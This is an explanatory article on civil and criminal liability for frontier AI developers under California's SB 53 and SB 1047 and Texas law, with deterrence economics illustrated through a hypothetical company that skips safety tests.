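# Civil and Criminal Liability for AI Developers and the Enforcement of State AI Laws

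## What is the difference between civil and criminal liability for an AI developer?

American law divides liability, or legal responsibility for conduct that breaks a rule or harms someone, into two kinds. Civil liability ends in a payment or a court order, while criminal liability ends in a conviction and, for a person, possibly prison. The distinction applies to AI companies as it does to banks and drug makers, but it has become particularly important for them since 2024, when state legislators began writing laws for companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, and had to decide what happens to a company that breaks them.

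California was the first state to enact a statute specifically on frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. A company that fails to do so faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but the statute creates no crime. Legislators had removed the criminal penalty from an earlier California bill, SB 1047, before the governor vetoed it in 2024.

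### How the two kinds of case differ

The Mississippi Bar's *The Difference Between a Civil and Criminal Case* explains that criminal law treats a crime as an act against society rather than against an individual. The government therefore brings the case. In a civil case, the plaintiff, the party who sues, is often a private person or company. But the state can also be a civil plaintiff, so a state that takes an AI company to court may be bringing a civil case. One event can lead to both kinds of case. CriminalDefenseLawyer's *What Is the Difference Between Civil and Criminal Court?* gives the example of a pedestrian who sues a drunk driver over an injury while the driver also faces criminal charges.

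Criminal cases require stronger proof than civil cases. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court described three standards of proof. In an ordinary civil case, the plaintiff must prove the claim by a "preponderance of the evidence", meaning that it is more likely true than not. A prosecutor must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. Some courts apply an intermediate standard, "clear and convincing" evidence, when a civil plaintiff alleges fraud, because a mistaken finding would damage the defendant's reputation as well as cost money.

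The Court explained these standards as a way to divide the risk of a wrong verdict. In a private dispute over money, the two sides share that risk about equally. In a criminal trial, society takes almost all of it and accepts that some guilty defendants will go free. It is less clear how much the wording affects jurors, and the Court conceded that no studies had directly examined the question. Jury voting rules add to the difference between civil and criminal trials. An interviewee in UW Law's *Three-Minute Legal Talks* counts 27 states that allow civil verdicts without unanimity (Washington accepts ten jurors out of twelve), while criminal verdicts must be unanimous.

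Criminal liability usually also requires a particular state of mind, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness, which lawyers call *mens rea*. When a federal criminal statute does not mention *mens rea*, the Supreme Court presumes that Congress meant to require it, and has repeatedly called crimes without it "disfavored", according to the law-firm paper *Strict Vicarious Criminal Liability for Corporations and Corporate Executives* (2014).

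Civil rules vary more in whether they require intent. SB 53 penalises a large developer that fails to report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control of a model that injures someone, within 15 days of discovering it, and makes no exception for a company that forgot. Other civil statutes do require intent. Texas's AI law, as the National Law Review describes it, prohibits developing a system to intentionally encourage people to harm themselves or others. Liability under that law depends on the developer's purpose, so a developer is not liable merely because somebody else misuses the system.

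A company has no mind, but it acts through its people, so courts usually attribute their crimes to it, according to the legal guide *Corporations, Directors, And Officers*. Federal courts generally do this whatever the employee's rank, while some states, including Arizona, count only the acts of directors or senior managers. Under the federal rule, a company is liable for crimes that employees commit in its interest, and the employees remain liable for their own, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Corporate Criminal Liability*. Prosecutors need not charge the company. Under Justice Department guidelines, they should weigh factors including its history of misconduct, its cooperation and whether it had a compliance programme.

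### Damages, civil penalties and criminal punishment

Public debate tends to use "liability" for three different sanctions. Damages are money a defendant pays to compensate a person it harmed. A civil penalty is money it pays to the state for breaking a rule, without a criminal conviction. Criminal punishment follows a conviction and can include fines, probation and prison.

The civil penalty is the unusual one of the three, as the U.S. Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *SEC v. Jarkesy* shows. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, accused the fund manager George Jarkesy and his firm of misleading investors. The agency heard the case itself, without a jury. It imposed a $300,000 civil penalty on Jarkesy and the firm, ordered them to stop violating the law, made the firm disgorge its earnings (give up the money it had made through the unlawful conduct)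 and barred Jarkesy from the securities industry. Although the case was civil, several of these sanctions fell on an individual.

The Court held that Jarkesy had a right to a jury trial, largely because of the nature of the penalty. It distinguished money that restores a victim's position from money meant to punish or deter a wrongdoer. The SEC can levy penalties even when no investor has lost anything, and the maximum rises if the violation involved deceit or recklessness. A civil penalty is therefore a punishment that the government can obtain through a civil case, but it carries no prison sentence.

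This also explains two statements about SB 53 that might look contradictory. *What They Are Saying*, a press release from the office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, said that the attorney general would impose civil penalties and that the bill created no new liability for harms caused by AI systems. Both are true, because the penalties punish violations of the bill's rules and the bill does not change the law of damages. California changed that law separately. Since January 2026, subject to some exclusions, when an injured person sues a company over its AI, the company cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

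| | Damages | Civil penalty | Criminal punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who brings the case | The injured person or company | An attorney general or agency | A prosecutor |
| What they must show | Harm, and the defendant's responsibility for it | A broken rule, even if it harmed nobody | A crime, usually including *mens rea* |
| Usual standard of proof | More likely than not | More likely than not | Beyond a reasonable doubt |
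| Who receives the money | The injured party | The state | The state |
| Can an individual go to prison? | No | No | Yes |

### One company, three kinds of case

Larkfield, a hypothetical developer, has $2 billion in annual revenue and trained its newest model with more than 10^26 computing operations. This makes it a "large frontier developer" under SB 53, which sets the revenue threshold at $500 million. Its published safety plan promises that outside experts will test each new model's ability to carry out cyberattacks before release. As the launch approaches, managers cancel the outside tests, but the report Larkfield publishes with the model states that it followed the plan in full.

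Larkfield has already violated SB 53 in two ways, even though nobody has suffered a loss yet. The statute requires a large developer to comply with its own plan and separately forbids materially false or misleading statements about that compliance. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, without proving that the model is dangerous or that the tests would have found a problem.

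Larkfield may have a defence to the second charge, because the ban on false statements does not cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. If the report's writer had relied on a convincing but mistaken test log, the company might escape that charge, though it would still have skipped the tests. It is hard to predict how many violations a court would find, because SB 53 sets its maximum penalty "per violation" without a rule for counting them. The Texas law, by contrast, allows up to $200,000 a day for a continuing violation.

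Suppose that a criminal gang uses the model to break into a hospital chain's billing system, and the chain loses $40 million. SB 53 does not let the chain recover the money, because only the attorney general can collect the penalty. But the statute leaves existing remedies in place, so the chain can sue Larkfield for damages under ordinary negligence law. It would have to show that Larkfield failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the loss. The cancelled tests are good evidence of carelessness. Causation will be much harder to prove, because Larkfield can argue that the testers would have missed the weakness or that the gang would have used another company's model. If the chain wins, the award could be forty times the maximum penalty for a single violation, because damages depend on the size of the loss.

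A prosecutor would start from the same false sentence in the report but would need more than either of them. SB 53 creates no criminal offence, so the prosecutor would have to bring a charge under general criminal law. Fraud is the obvious candidate if Larkfield used the statement to win over investors or customers. The prosecutor would then have to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that a particular person knew the statement was false. Emails showing that one manager cancelled the tests and later approved the report might be enough. If one team cancelled the tests and another wrote the report without knowing this, the criminal case would probably fail, but Larkfield would still face the civil penalty for ignoring the plan. If the prosecutor succeeded, the manager could go to prison, and under the federal rule Larkfield itself could be convicted of the manager's crime.

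An employee could also sue Larkfield. Suppose a safety engineer reports the cancelled tests to the attorney general and loses her job. SB 53 allows employees who work on critical safety risks to sue over this kind of retaliation. Once she shows that her report contributed to the dismissal, Larkfield must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

### Who can enforce the law

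Four kinds of enforcer appear in these cases, and each can ask for different things:

- An attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, can seek civil penalties and, where a statute allows it, an injunction, which is a court order to do something or to stop doing it.
- An agency can seek whatever its statute provides, which in the SEC's case includes penalties, disgorgement and bans from the industry. California's Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports under SB 53 but has no power to penalise anyone for a missing one.
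- A private plaintiff can seek damages or an injunction. To sue over a breach of a regulatory statute, the plaintiff generally needs a private right of action, meaning the statute's permission to do so. SB 53 gives one to whistleblowers, and the Texas law gives none to anybody.
- A prosecutor can seek a conviction, with a fine for a company and a fine, probation or prison for an individual.

### Deterrence and the chilling effect

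Most of the companies that a sanction is meant to influence will never appear in court. Deterrence occurs when an expected sanction prevents unlawful conduct. For example, Larkfield's managers run the outside tests because they expect a sanction if they don't. A chilling effect occurs when a feared sanction discourages lawful and useful conduct. Larkfield might write a vaguer safety plan because the attorney general can enforce every specific promise in it, or hold back a model that would have helped hospitals find weaknesses in their security.

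Both effects come from the same fear, so a law can easily produce both. The chilling effect is likely to be worse when companies cannot tell where the legal line is, or expect courts to make mistakes, because the safe response is to stay far from the line. This is one reason standards of proof and *mens rea* matter, since they protect people who made an honest error. The changes to SB 53 show how hard it is to separate the two effects. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, legislators exempted reasonable statements made in good faith and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The exemption helps only developers who were trying to tell the truth, while the lower maximum also helps dishonest ones.

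Fear can silence employees as well as developers. Under SB 53, a judge deciding whether to grant a whistleblower a temporary injunction must consider the "chilling effect" that the company's conduct may have on other employees' willingness to assert their rights.

### Why states have written these laws

Congress could regulate AI developers nationally, and a federal statute could displace state law, which is known as preemption. By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law, and state politicians give this as their reason for acting. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, cited the lack of a federal framework when he signed SB 53. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, made the same argument at a panel and added that states can test different approaches for Congress to learn from (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

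The federal government has tried harder to restrain state AI laws than to replace them, with limited success. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The main attempts since then have been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, and Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that none is a statute. Political pressure has sometimes been more effective than legal measures. Fiefia's bill on frontier AI died in the Utah Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

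The technology industry wants a single national standard, arguing that different state rules are costly, especially for small companies. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would originally have barred states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as incident reporting. Lori Trahan, a Democrat and one of its two sponsors, is now rewriting it to preserve stricter state laws. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, still think the states may move faster than Congress.

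## How large must a penalty be to deter, and when does it deter too much?

To judge whether a penalty will deter a violation, economists compare what a company gains from it with the penalty it can expect. The modern form of this comparison comes from Becker (1968). *Crime and Punishment* explains offending without special theories of criminal character, arguing that people break the law when they expect to do better that way than by spending their time and money on something else. Becker meant "crime" broadly enough to include tax evasion and traffic violations, so the argument applies to civil penalties as well as to prison.

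### The expected penalty

Suppose that a violation brings a gain G, that the state punishes it with probability p, and that the penalty is F. The violator keeps G if nobody finds out and is left with G − F otherwise. On average the violation is worth:

(1 − p) × G + p × (G − F) = G − pF

The violation therefore pays only if G is larger than pF. To deter it, the penalty must be larger than G divided by p.

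Suppose that Larkfield, the hypothetical developer that cancelled its outside tests, saves $20 million by doing so, and its managers see a 25% chance that the attorney general will find out and win in court. The penalty must then exceed $80 million to deter them. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so a single maximum penalty has an expected cost of $250,000, a little over 1% of the saving. Better detection cannot close this gap, because even a certain penalty of $1 million would leave Larkfield $19 million better off. A court could close it by finding more than 80 violations in the same conduct and imposing the maximum penalty for each.

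A penalty can deter too much, though, because preventing some violations costs more than the harm they cause. Becker wanted to minimise the total loss to society, which includes both the harm from offences and the cost of catching and punishing offenders. If detection were free and certain, the best fine would equal the harm, and a company that gained more than that from breaking the rule would break it and pay. When the state catches only some offenders, the traditional advice is to divide the harm by the probability of punishment. If skipping the tests causes $50 million of expected harm and the chance of punishment is one in four, the fine is $200 million, and Larkfield runs the tests. If the expected harm is only $5 million, the fine is $20 million, its expected cost is $5 million, and Larkfield skips the tests. Society is then $15 million better off, because the tests would have cost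 $20 million. A fine of $100 million in the second case would deter too much, because its expected cost of $25 million would lead Larkfield to run the tests. This problem would not arise if skipping safety tests always cost society more than it saved the company.

In the formula, p and F are also interchangeable, since halving one and doubling the other leaves pF unchanged. Investigators cost money and a larger fine costs almost nothing, so the cheapest policy in theory is a tiny chance of an enormous fine. Becker saw that this may fail in practice, because judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very high. He also cited studies of seven serious crimes in which offenders responded more to the probability of conviction than to the length of the sentence. Those were crimes such as robbery and car theft, so the finding may not apply to a company's board. The most basic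 limit is what the company can pay. If Larkfield had only a 1% chance of being caught, the fine would have to exceed $2 billion, its entire annual revenue.

### Defendants who cannot pay

In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analyzed what happens when a defendant owes more than it has. In his example, someone with $30,000 in assets who could cause a $100,000 accident will treat it as a $30,000 accident. Similarly, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because it would never have to pay most of them.

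The effect on safety spending can be large. Suppose that Larkfield has $5 billion in assets and is about to release a model that could cause a $50 billion disaster, and that the outside tests would cut the probability of this from 1% to 0.9%. The tests are worth $50 million to society (0.1% of $50 billion) but only $5 million to Larkfield (0.1% of the $5 billion it could lose). Since they cost $20 million, Larkfield skips them. A statutory cap has the same effect. If a penalty is capped at $1 million, it gives Larkfield the same incentives it would give a company with only $1 million in assets.

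Companies in this position also have little reason to buy liability insurance. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover, seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on somebody else. A state can make insurance compulsory, but Shavell found that the result depends on what insurers can observe. If they can check a company's precautions and price the policy accordingly, the company will take proper care. If they can't, compulsory insurance may make things worse, because the company no longer risks even its own assets. Shavell gave a safety device as an example of something easy to check, and a utility's training of its nuclear plant operators as something hard to check. An insurer could easily verify that Larkfield had commissioned outside tests, but it would struggle to find out whether anyone had acted on the results.

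A state can also require a minimum level of assets. This keeps out companies that could not pay for a disaster, but it also keeps out some that ought to operate. Shavell described a chemical plant that might cause several million dollars of damage but whose expected losses are only $100,000 because an accident is unlikely. A $2 million asset requirement would exclude owners with less, even if they would willingly pay the $100,000. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, again found these trade-offs in both policies. In AI, an asset requirement would tend to favour the largest developers.

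### Liability or safety rules

If damages cannot make a company careful, the state can order it to be careful in advance. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984) identifies four considerations that determine which method works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each method costs to administer.

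For frontier AI, some of these considerations favour liability and others favour rules. Developers know much more about their models than any state agency does, which favours liability because it leaves the choice of precautions to them. Administrative cost probably favours liability too, since courts act only after somebody is hurt, whereas a regulator has to check every developer. But a disaster could exceed any developer's assets, and some careless developers would never face a claim because victims may not be able to trace a harm to a particular model. Both problems favour rules. Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), concluded that using both is generally best, because regulators know too little and liability reaches too few of those who cause harm. SB 53 fits this conclusion fairly well, since its safety plans draw on developers'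 own knowledge and victims can still sue.

However, a company that follows every rule does not pay for the harm it still causes, so it may do more of a dangerous activity than it should.

### Why economists treat prison as a last resort

A fine moves money from the offender to the state, so Becker put its social cost at about zero. Prison has a higher social cost because the prisoner loses freedom and earnings, and the public pays for guards and buildings.

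Shavell and A. Mitchell Polinsky concluded in *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment* (1984) that a state should use fines as far as the offender's wealth allows before it adds prison. On this reasoning, Larkfield's case does not call for prison, at least for the company's decision as a whole, because a company with $2 billion in revenue can pay the necessary penalty of just over $80 million. A legislature that finds a $1 million cap too weak should raise the cap before it adds prison.

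The argument changes once the manager and the company have different interests. Suppose the manager who cancelled the tests gets a $2 million bonus for launching on time and sees a 10% chance of being held personally responsible. A fine alone would have to exceed $20 million to deter the manager, and few managers have that much. A large enough penalty on Larkfield would give it a reason to deter managers itself, by withholding bonuses or firing people who skip tests. But a company cannot recover $20 million from an employee who doesn't have it, and its directors may not know what the manager did. The economic case for individual criminal liability is strongest in such cases. Shavell also listed criminal sanctions among the remedies for defendants with too few assets, but noted that their social cost makes them less useful.

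### What vague standards do

The analysis so far has assumed that the company knows exactly what the law requires. But much of the law uses words like "reasonable", and a company has to guess how a court will apply them. Calfee and Craswell studied this problem in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), a Federal Trade Commission working paper, and *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986), a journal article. They found that uncertainty can lead a company to do either too little or too much.

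In an invented example, a developer called Larkfield can test a model for one, two or three months, at $10 million a month. More testing reduces the expected harm, but the third month prevents only $6 million of it, so two months is best for society. Larkfield must pay for all the harm if a court finds that it tested too little. The amounts below are in millions of dollars, and the percentages are the chance that a court finds against Larkfield.

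| Months of testing | Cost of testing | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Larkfield's cost, clear two-month rule | Larkfield's cost, vague rule | Larkfield's cost, vague rule with weak enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10 | 45 | 55 | 55 (100%) | 50.5 (90%) | 23.5 (30%) |
| Two | 20 | 30 | 50 | 20 (0%) | 35 (50%) | 26 (20%) |
| Three | 30 | 24 | 54 | 30 (0%) | 32.4 (10%) | 32.4 (10%) |

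Under the clear rule, Larkfield tests for two months, which is the right amount. Under the vague rule, it tests for a third month, which costs $10 million and prevents only $6 million of harm, because the extra testing cuts its chance of losing in court from 50% to 10%. Under weak enforcement, it stops after one month because it will probably escape liability whatever it does.

Calfee and Craswell expressed the balance between these pressures as a formula. Let L be the expected harm when the company takes the right amount of care, and q the chance that it is still held liable. L′ and q′ are the rates at which each of them rises as the company becomes less careful. The company's incentive then depends on the sign of:

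(1 − q) × L′ − q′ × L

If the result is positive, the company takes too little care, because it may escape paying for the harm. If it is negative, the company takes too much, because extra care protects it in court. Over-compliance is therefore more likely when a little more care greatly improves the company's chances in court. Larkfield over-complies in the example even though courts are as likely to err in one direction as the other.

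The formula implies that under-compliance is most likely when proper care would reduce the risk almost to zero, because L is then very small and the second part of the formula nearly disappears. So if good safety practice can make a disaster extremely unlikely, a vague duty to take reasonable care may leave developers too careless. Critics of vague AI laws usually worry instead that these laws will make developers too cautious.

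The traditional advice to divide the harm by the probability of punishment can also fail when the law is vague. In the two-month case, the chance of liability is 50%, so the advice would double the damages. That makes three months of testing even more attractive, with an expected cost of $34.8 million compared with $50 million for two. Halving the damages works better, because two months then costs Larkfield $27.5 million, less than either alternative. Calfee and Craswell showed that the right multiplier can be below one. Courts could also charge a careless company only for the harm beyond what a careful one would have caused. That removes the incentive to over-comply, although the company may still take too little care. Craswell later found in *Deterrence and Damages* (1999) that the best penalty can be higher or lower than the traditional advice suggests, depending on how the law sets penalties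 and how the chance of punishment varies with the conduct.

According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017), legal uncertainty harms companies when regulators are more likely to pursue worse violations. An attorney general with a small staff would probably choose cases this way.

### Three sources of the chilling effect

These models help distinguish three reasons a law might chill useful work. Its penalties may be too severe, its rules too vague or individuals' exposure to liability too great, and each problem needs a different remedy.

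Severity alone has less effect than many people in the public debate assume. Under the clear two-month rule, a company that tests for two months pays nothing, so doubling the penalty would not change its behaviour. A severe penalty discourages lawful conduct only if companies think they might be punished by mistake or might break the rule by accident. It can also make companies obey a bad rule, as in the case where the tests cost $20 million and prevent $5 million of harm.

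The penalty for breaking a vague rule causes much over-compliance only if it is large. If Larkfield faced a fixed penalty under the vague rule instead of damages, the third month of testing would cut its chance of paying by 40 percentage points. That month costs $10 million, so Larkfield would do it only if the penalty exceeded $25 million. A $1 million penalty would justify at most $400,000 of extra caution. Companies may still fear a vague law for other reasons, such as the publicity of a lawsuit, but a penalty that small cannot explain much over-compliance. The remedy for vagueness is a clearer rule, or a defence for honest mistakes like the one in SB 53.

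Personal liability can deter lawful work even when the risk is small, because an individual can be punished for a mistake but receives little of the benefit of the work. Suppose a release would earn Larkfield $300 million and earn the manager who approves it a $100,000 bonus. The manager sees a 1% chance of a mistaken prosecution and would pay $20 million to avoid one. The expected personal cost is $200,000, twice the bonus, so the manager refuses to sign. Calfee and Craswell showed that risk aversion increases the pressure to over-comply, and a person facing prison is likely to be much more risk-averse than a company facing a fine. *Mens rea* requirements reduce the fear of mistaken prosecution.

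### Punitive damages for risks that nobody can insure

None of the ordinary tools works well for a disaster so large that no company or insurer could pay for it, or that leaves no functioning court to award damages. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed that courts charge developers for uninsurable risks before the disaster happens. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that somebody can sue over, and the incident shows that the developer also risked a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages (money awarded beyond compensation) to reflect that larger risk.

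The calculation resembles the traditional deterrence formula. Suppose that releasing a model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion disaster, an expected loss of $100 million, and that the same weakness has a 10% chance of causing a smaller incident. A $1 billion punitive award for the smaller incident makes the developer's expected payment $100 million, equal to the expected loss from the disaster. The developer then has a reason to reduce the risk before release if it can do so for less than that.

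American courts generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil's proposal would allow them without malice or recklessness. He also favours compulsory insurance and strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it took reasonable care.

The smaller incident may never happen, and if a disaster comes without warning, there is no earlier case in which to award anything. Developers respond to the threat of an award before any incident occurs, so a reasonable chance of an incident is enough, but the award must grow as that chance shrinks. At a 0.1% chance, it would have to be $100 billion, and the developer would again be unable to pay. Compulsory insurance helps only up to the amount that insurers will cover.

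Juries would also have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. Supporters can answer that regulators must make similar guesses when they set safety rules, and that charging a developer nothing treats the probability as zero, which is surely wrong. But awards would still be hard to predict, and a developer that cannot predict them will try hard to avoid any incident that might trigger one, including by holding back useful models.

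Weil's award would also face a constitutional problem. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of compensation would satisfy due process. If the smaller incident caused $10 million of harm, Weil's award would be a hundred times that. The Court has sometimes considered the harm that conduct could have caused, as in *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), which supporters could cite. It is much less clear that the Court would accept an award based mainly on harm to people who are not part of the case.

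Developers don't capture all the benefits of their models, so if they had to pay for every risk, they might develop too little. Supporters of liability can reply that governments could subsidise the benefits directly, and that this is better than letting companies impose risks on strangers for free. The disagreement is largely about how big the uncaptured benefits are and whether governments would actually provide the subsidies.

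### What the models leave out

The most important factor missing from Becker's formula is probably reputation. If Larkfield were sued over cancelled safety tests, it could lose customers, investors and staff as well as paying the penalty. With a 25% chance of detection and a $1 million penalty, these other losses would have to exceed $79 million to make cancelling the tests unprofitable. That is about 4% of Larkfield's annual revenue, which seems possible for a company that sells to hospitals or banks. A small penalty could then deter by making the violation public, but only if customers care about it.

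The people who run AI companies may also care about things other than money. Becker allowed for this by including "psychic" income in the gain from an offence, but he gave no way to measure it. A developer strongly committed to safety might run the tests without any penalty. But a developer who believes the world will be safer if it builds the most powerful systems before its rivals do may value speed so highly that a penalty large enough to deter an ordinary company would not deter it.

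Competition also affects the gain, because skipping the tests saves Larkfield time. Suppose that $15 million of the $20 million comes from launching ahead of a rival. If the rival must run the same tests and Larkfield expects it to comply, the gain from cheating falls to $5 million, and the penalty needed to deter Larkfield falls from just above $80 million to just above $20 million. A law that binds every serious competitor can therefore deter with smaller penalties than a law that binds only some. If the rival is in a country where the law doesn't apply, the gain is $20 million again.

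## Why did California's SB 1047 drop its criminal penalty?

Until August 2024, SB 1047 would have required a senior officer of each large AI developer to certify the company's safety work under penalty of perjury. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, removed that requirement after investors and startup groups warned that it could send developers to jail. They had misread the bill, but the perjury clause was easy to attack and would rarely have led to a conviction, so removing it probably seemed like a minor concession. The concession was larger than it seemed, because almost nothing replaced the clause.

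The bill covered only very large models. From June it applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million, with a separate threshold for companies that fine-tune (further train) someone else's large model. Developers had to write and follow a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. These rules aimed to prevent "critical harms", such as a biological weapon that causes mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that does $500 million of damage.

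### What officers had to certify

Wiener introduced the bill on February 7, 2024. *SB 1047* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the March 20 version, describes a demanding certification requirement. Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination" by reasonably excluding the possibility that the model would have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability, such as making a biological weapon much easier to build. A developer that made this determination avoided many of the bill's safeguards but had to certify it under penalty of perjury, in effect swearing to a prediction about a model it had not yet trained.

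Under the March version, a developer that made a good-faith error still complied with the bill if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other requirements. This protection did not cover unreasonable determinations.

Over the next three months, legislators changed both what developers swore to and how sure they had to be. The April 16 version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption" and extended the perjury clause to a yearly certificate of compliance, which developers without the exemption had to file. The California Legislature's June 5 version required "reasonable assurance" that a model was not hazardous, which it said "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Later that month, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's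 *SB 1047* (2024) proposed abolishing the exemption. The Legislature did so, and developers no longer had to swear to the safety of an untrained model.

The California Legislature's July 3 version was the last with a perjury clause. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to certify compliance every year while the model was in use. The developer also had to file a certificate within 30 days of first releasing a model. Each certificate had to cover:

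- the "nature and magnitude of critical harms" that the model might reasonably cause or enable
- the risk that following the safety protocol "may be insufficient" to prevent those harms
- how the officer had checked the company's compliance, including the documents reviewed and the tests performed.

Most of this described work that the company had already done, but the statements about harm still called for prediction.

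| Version | What the developer certified | Under penalty of perjury? | Civil penalty possible without harm or imminent risk? | Injunction possible without harm or imminent risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 20 | Before training, that the model would not be hazardous; otherwise, yearly compliance | Only the safety determination | Yes | No |
| July 3 | Compliance and an account of the risks, after release and then yearly | Yes | Yes | No |
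| Final (August) | Much the same as in July | No | No | Yes |

### Could a founder have gone to jail?

Perjury is a felony in California and carries up to four years in prison. A prosecutor would have had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the officer's statement was false, that it mattered, and that the officer knew it was false. The Brookings commentary *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) quotes California's requirement that the defendant make the false statement "willfully."

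Some opponents described a much broader crime. According to Brookings, Y Combinator, which funds and mentors startups, promoted the idea that AI developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse" of their software. Another critic said the bill would let a state agency jail people "for the thoughtcrime of doing AI research". Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, said more cautiously that the bill would impose civil and "in some cases criminal" liability on startups and their founders.

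Wiener replied to both firms in a letter that "good faith mistakes are not perjury," and that neither are wrong predictions about a model or the harms that result from it.

The July version of the bill supports Wiener's position over Y Combinator's. Perjury requires knowledge, and somebody who fails to anticipate a misuse does not know about it. The officer who signed the certificate risked prosecution, not the engineers who wrote the software, although at a young company that officer might well be a founder. Andreessen Horowitz's narrower statement was accurate, since a founder who lied in the certificate could have faced prosecution.

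Suppose that Larkfield's chief technology officer certifies that the company's new model could not reasonably help anyone make a biological weapon. If nobody at Larkfield has found evidence to the contrary, the officer has not committed perjury, even if a terrorist later uses the model to make such a weapon. But if the officer has read a test report in which the model gave working instructions, and leaves it out, the prosecutor has a strong case even if nobody is hurt. The case is harder if one engineer warned of the danger and the officer considered the warning and disagreed, because the prosecutor would have to prove that the officer privately believed the engineer.

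Brookings notes that prosecutors seldom bring perjury cases, and win even fewer, because intent is so hard to prove, as it can be in cases like this last one. It sees the threat of perjury mainly as a way to impress on people that they must tell the truth. It also reports a concern that an ambitious prosecutor could abuse the clause, but suggests that deliberate lies about such large dangers might deserve criminal punishment.

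### Why a small risk could still frighten people

In an August 2, 2024 letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz conceded that he was "generally correct" that perjury requires purposeful conduct. Its better argument concerned what officers had to certify. Unlike a witness who swears to have seen a car run a red light, an officer who swears to the magnitude of harms that a model may reasonably cause must choose which risks to mention and how serious to make them sound. The firm feared that officers could face criminal liability for leaving out a dire but unlikely outcome, and that the threat would discourage AI development.

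The knowledge requirement addresses much of this concern, but California law gives officers some reason to worry. Section 125 of the state's Penal Code treats an unqualified statement of something the speaker does not know to be true as equivalent to a knowing falsehood. An officer who certified full compliance without checking could therefore be criminally liable without intending to lie. Officers could protect themselves by stating the limits of what they knew, and the required description of their checks would have given them a place to do so.

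The chilling effect would have depended on how likely officers thought a mistaken prosecution was. If an officer would pay $20 million to avoid one, as in the earlier example of the Larkfield manager, a 1 in 10,000 chance of prosecution is equivalent to a cost of $2,000 per certificate. Few chief technology officers would refuse to sign over that amount, but some might refuse at the 1% chance in that example. The evidence on perjury prosecutions suggests that the true risk was much closer to the lower figure, at least for officers who tried to tell the truth. But claims like Y Combinator's could have made honest officers more afraid than the law justified.

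Andreessen Horowitz also predicted that lawyers would advise companies to list every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates less informative. It cited research on financial reporting that found that, beyond a certain point, more disclosure is associated with worse decisions by analysts. Overlong lists seem more likely than officers refusing to sign, because a longer list takes little effort and protects the person signing it. The firm added that startups would have to buy expensive outside advice, whereas large companies already employ many lawyers.

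It also made the outdated objection that developers would have to certify risks before their products were commercially available. That was true of the safety determination in the March version, but the July version gave developers 30 days after release.

### The August amendments

Wiener's amendments of August 15 removed the perjury clause. They also dropped the Frontier Model Division, a planned state agency that would have received the certificates, and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases. Wiener said the changes addressed "core concerns from industry leaders", according to THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024).

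The certificate became a "statement of compliance" addressed to the attorney general. The same officer still had to sign it, and its contents hardly changed. One small edit addressed Andreessen Horowitz's point about prediction. The July version called for the nature and magnitude of potential harms, while the final version called for "an assessment" of them. An officer can honestly give an assessment that proves wrong, so this edit would have reduced officers' legal risk even if the perjury clause had stayed.

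According to Brookings, the amended bill replaced the perjury penalty with California's standard civil liability for lying in documents submitted to the government. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, similarly wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the statements would "conform with existing law" on false documents and that the bill would create no new criminal liability.

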